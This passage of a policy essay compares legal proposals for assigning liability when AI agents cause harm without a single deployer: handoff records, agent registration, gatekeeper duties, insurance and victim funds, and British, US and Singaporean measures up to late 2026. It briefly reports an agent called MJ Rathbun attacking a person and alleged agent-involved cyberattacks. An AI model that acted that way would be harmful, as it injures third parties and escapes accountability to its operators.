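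The duty would arise when a company supplied AI for an activity that a regulator already oversees. Regulators could enforce it directly or, as in British finance, through the contracts that regulated firms sign. The mildest version is guidance on what information a business should request from its suppliers. Suppliers wouldn't have to provide the information, but they would find it harder to refuse during negotiations. Mara lacks that bargaining power over a model developer, so for personal agents the agent provider would have to request the information.

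Many suppliers are foreign, and their governments may object. Reed and colleagues cite the US government's response to a British consultation on children's lives online. Overlapping rules are another problem. An EU bank that uses AI for credit scoring already has to follow data protection, consumer credit, equality and financial rules as well as the AI Act. If it finds bias while monitoring the system for one regulator, it may create evidence that it has broken several other laws. A model developer with customers in 40 countries could face a different set of overlapping rules in each.

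British financial regulators plan to cooperate with a foreign supplier's home regulator, which could work if that country has similar rules. Reed and colleagues are fairly hopeful about finance, where regulators already coordinate internationally, but much less hopeful about online content, where countries disagree about what to restrict. It is therefore more realistic to start with agents that move money than with agents that post content.

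They also doubt that regulators have the expertise to identify risks across a whole supply chain, and suggest requiring the major AI providers to do the analysis. Those companies have the best-informed staff, but they would be assessing their own products. Microsoft, one of those providers, funded the research.

### A record of every handoff

Suppliers can't easily fix a fault that arises between two companies' agents, because neither company can see all of it. Srinivasan would require a record each time one agent hands a task to another. The record would show which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. In Mara's case, an investigator could find the mistake in minutes, because the record would show a request for a ticket on "04/05" and a purchase for 5 April.

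The companies running the agents would hold this duty, and the handoff would trigger it even if no harm followed. Srinivasan points out that the OpenTelemetry project has published standard ways to record an agent's actions. No law requires companies to use them across a chain of agents. A regulator could fine a company for missing records, or a court could presume that those records would have supported the claimant.

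A record may explain a mistake like this without settling who should pay for it, so Srinivasan also wants legislators to decide how to divide liability when agents from several companies combine without a person choosing them. One of her options is to presume that the main agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. This seems to be her most useful suggestion for Mara, who would have someone to claim against even if part of the record were missing. The developer could reduce its risk by requiring sub-agents to use one date format.

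Loss of privacy is the most serious drawback. A full record of Mara's errand could contain her travel plans, the names of her photographs and parts of her messages, and four companies might each keep a copy. Reed and colleagues would go further and give human reviewers access to a system's logs while it runs, a clear way to report problems and possibly the power to suspend the system. They accept that people would need automation to do this, and note that the Mills Review recommended an AI-based system of supervision for the FCA. Continuous monitoring of agents would also monitor the people who use them.

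Companies could reduce this risk by storing a digital fingerprint of each message, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message. Only one company would need to keep the message itself, for perhaps 90 days, and a court could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it. But a fingerprint can't recreate a deleted message, so people who discovered the harm after the deletion couldn't use the message as evidence.

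### Telling one agent from another

Srinivasan adds that even perfect records are of little use if nobody can connect an agent to the party responsible for it. *How to Count AIs*, a legal paper, similarly argues that liability needs a way to tell one agent from another, which is much harder with software than with people. A provider may run a million copies of the same agent, and two agents may share one user's account. An agent can also keep its name while the technology behind it changes. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, ran on models from several companies. An identity attached to the operator's installation would have lasted through those changes, unlike one attached to the model.

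*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that governments register agents much as they register companies. Someone who wants to sue a company can look up where to send the legal papers without tracing its shareholders. Registration would give agents a public and lasting identity too. If a legislature made users or model developers liable, the register would connect each agent to an accountable person or business. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to sue and be sued in their own names, in which case they would also need assets or insurance to pay claims.

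The businesses that deal with agents would be the main enforcers. A shop or bank would have to check an agent's registration, much as an employer can face a penalty for failing to check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. If an agent broke the rules, the government could revoke its registration, which would quickly make it commercially useless. This would also work on agents run from abroad, even if the government couldn't reach the operator, because they would need registration to do business with local companies.

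Registration only works if a business can tell that a visitor is an agent. Some agents already look like ordinary human traffic, and criminals would have a strong incentive to make theirs look human too. To keep unregistered agents out, a website might have to ask all its visitors to prove they are human, which would be a serious burden on people who want to read or write anonymously.

Registration could also expose what people use their agents for, such as finding a divorce lawyer. Car number plates offer a reasonable compromise, because anyone can see the number but only people with a good reason can find out who keeps the car. The public register could show the provider of Mara's agent, and the provider could reveal her identity only under a court order. If someone runs their own agent, the registration authority would have to keep the operator's name.

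*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing technical standards and tools don't establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether someone gave it legal authority to act. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent help software communicate, and other tools can confirm that an agent exists and has a valid key. Blycha and colleagues propose a legal register that links each agent to a person or company, along with machine-readable rules that software would check before each action. A rule against spending more than 500 euros without approval, for example, would have stopped Mara's agent from buying the 640-euro ticket. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of its limits. These participants are likely to include the operators who most want to avoid responsibility.

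Companies have begun to build their own identity schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets approved agents sign their requests so that shops can recognise them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates a signed record of what a user has authorised. These schemes could prevent many disputes, but no law requires operators to join them. Hadfield adds that a private scheme can manage only the relationships between its own members and the parties to a transaction. It can't give rights to an affected third party such as Mara's hotel. Competing schemes may also fail to recognise each other's agents.

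### Checks by the services that agents use

Even an anonymous operator usually needs someone else's service. MJ Rathbun needed a GitHub account, for example, and an agent that buys things needs a way to pay. Legislators could therefore place duties on gatekeepers, including payment networks, app stores and online platforms, that begin when they let agents in. A gatekeeper that failed to make the required checks could be fined or have to pay part of the loss.

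Both penalties have precedents. The EU's Digital Services Act requires larger online marketplaces to collect a trader's name, address and proof of identity before letting it sell to consumers, and regulators can fine marketplaces that don't. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse most customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The bank that sent the payment and the one that received it usually split the cost, even though neither committed the fraud. Sharing the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to look more closely at its own customers.

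Gatekeepers can also do things that no agent provider can. In the earlier example of the 20-room hotel, the booking site could let agents hold no more than five rooms at once without a deposit. The site wouldn't have to know who owned the agents or find that any had misbehaved. A storage service could delay deletions, as Railway now does. But some checks need information that the gatekeeper doesn't have, such as the date Mara wanted to fly.

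GitHub could have asked the operator of MJ Rathbun to verify their identity before letting the agent contribute to other people's projects. Shambaugh could then have sought a court order for the name. But this requirement would also burden everyone else who contributes to open-source software under a pseudonym, often for good reasons. A narrower rule would require verification only for accounts that are declared to be automated or behave as if they are, though some human contributors would still have to prove that they were not machines.

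These duties would also give large companies more power. Amazon sells its own agents and has blocked Perplexity's and Meta's, so a legal duty to vet agents would make it easier to justify excluding competitors. Small shops couldn't afford to vet agents themselves and would probably accept whichever ones Visa or Google approved. Legislators could require gatekeepers to publish their criteria, apply them equally to their own agents and let rejected providers appeal to a regulator. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest app stores to offer developers fair terms of access. A duty to vet agents would be risky without such safeguards, but a duty to delay irreversible actions would help dominant companies much less.

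### Insurance and a fund for victims

None of these rules guarantees that the responsible party can pay. D'Souza's *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI* summarises work by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group compares ordinary liability (the "stick"), immunity for companies that take certain precautions (the "carrot"), and a scheme that compensates victims without requiring proof of fault (the "net"). It recommends more research into combining them.

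The most familiar option is compulsory insurance, which Interface suggests could work as it does for self-driving cars. The law could require agent providers to buy cover before offering an agent, and people who run their own agents might get cover through their home insurance. Insurers would have a financial reason to ask whether an agent can delete files without approval.

Insurers would struggle to set premiums because many agents can make the same mistake at once. Suppose a company insures a million agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a 5,000-euro loss in a year. It can expect 100 claims costing 500,000 euros, or 50 cents per agent. If a bad update then makes one agent in every hundred cause the same loss on the same day, the company owes 50 million euros. Insurers could cap what they pay, or the state could cover extreme losses, as the British government does for terrorism.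 Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage people from using agents at all if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

Insurance doesn't help if the operator is anonymous and never bought any. British motor insurers fund a body that compensates victims of untraced drivers. Legislators could create a similar body for victims of agents and fund it with a small charge on agent subscriptions and model use. Victims would need to show that an agent caused the harm, but wouldn't have to identify its operator.

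Careful providers would object to paying for strangers' agents, and a fund whose claims were hard to check would attract fraud. A hotel could post an accusation against itself and blame an unknown agent. The motor scheme has the same problem with drivers who damage their own cars, and it generally pays for property damage by an unidentified vehicle only if someone was also significantly injured. A similar limit would keep an agent fund affordable, but it would exclude Mara's hotel and probably Shambaugh. The fund would then be useful mainly for physical injuries and other severe harm, which agents have so far rarely caused.

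### The proposals and four kinds of missing deployer

The table compares the proposals in the four situations where responsibility is hardest to assign. It assumes that legislators would adopt each proposal on its own and that companies would comply.

| Proposal | Several suppliers behind one brand | Agents that meet at run time | An operator nobody can identify | Many agents, each acting reasonably |
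|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named company | Strong: one company answers for the whole agent | Good, if it also answers for sub-agents its software picks | Weak: the operator won't register | Weak: each company's agent worked properly |
| Supply-chain duties | Strong: each supplier fixes what it controls | Partial: suppliers may not know about each other | Weak: covers model developers but not the operator | Partial: a provider can limit its own agents |
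| Records of handoffs | Good: they help show which part failed | Strong: they show where an instruction changed | Weak: the operator controls the records | Partial: they reveal the pattern but no culprit |
| Registration and identity | Partial: the brand is already known | Good: each agent has a traceable owner | Partial: works only where services check | Weak: the owners did nothing wrong |
| Gatekeeper duties | Partial: a service can delay or reverse damage | Partial: a service may see only the last agent | Good: a service can verify or suspend the account | Strong: a service can limit agents as a group |
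| Insurance or a fund | Good: victims don't wait for suppliers to settle | Good, for the same reason | Partial: a fund could cover severe harm | Weak: there is no single accident to insure |

Some of the proposals would work better together. Handoff records depend on reliable identities, and registration depends on services checking it. A fund could recover some of its money if a register later helped identify the operator. The order in which legislators adopt them therefore matters. A duty to delay irreversible deletions could start immediately, because a storage service doesn't need to know whose agent sent the command. A ban on unregistered agents would be premature until websites had a reliable way to recognise them.

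### What governments had adopted by late 2026

Few of these ideas have become binding law for agents. Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. It advises organisations to limit what agents can do and to keep people accountable for them, but compliance is voluntary. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on agent standards, with identity as a priority. Companies can use such standards to identify agents, but the standards don't oblige them to.

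American legislators have focused more on lawsuits, as California did with AB 316. Two US Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law, and would make foreign developers appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. The RISE Act would protect developers from some claims over AI that professionals such as doctors use, if the developers published information about their models. Neither bill is mainly about agents. D'Souza reports the advocacy group's concern that federal and state immunity proposals might not secure meaningful safeguards in return.

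Some authorities are applying existing law. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. In Britain, the data protection regulator questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their testing of agents. Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that the regulator also opened a six-week call for evidence in October, which will inform guidance and a statutory code. The code could set out what data protection law requires of agent providers, but it would not cover errors such as a wrong ticket.

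The British government has also begun to plan for agents that cause serious harm. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), promised a specialist capability for responding to major incidents in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October. The government would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain the danger and support the people affected. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are helping to develop the plans.

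Narayan also said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The bill protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The changes might cover better investigation of AI incidents and reports of near misses, such as when an agent almost shuts down a pumping station. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government proposed an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details would depend on later regulations and a consultation with industry.

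This approach suits agents without a single deployer because an investigation can start from the affected service. If an agent disrupted a hospital, officials could begin with the hospital's systems and work back towards the suppliers, without first deciding which of them was legally responsible. However, the amendment concerns security incidents, so it does not help people with ordinary losses like Mara's.

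Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the new clause for giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But a power limited to companies in Britain would miss most of those whose models run the leading agents. The harder problem is enforcing the clause against a company that has no British staff or assets and refuses to cooperate.

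Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that some members of the House of Lords want ministers to have emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems quickly. With these powers, ministers could order a company to switch off an agent running on its own servers. They would have much more difficulty stopping an agent that someone runs at home on a downloaded model, because no company could switch it off.
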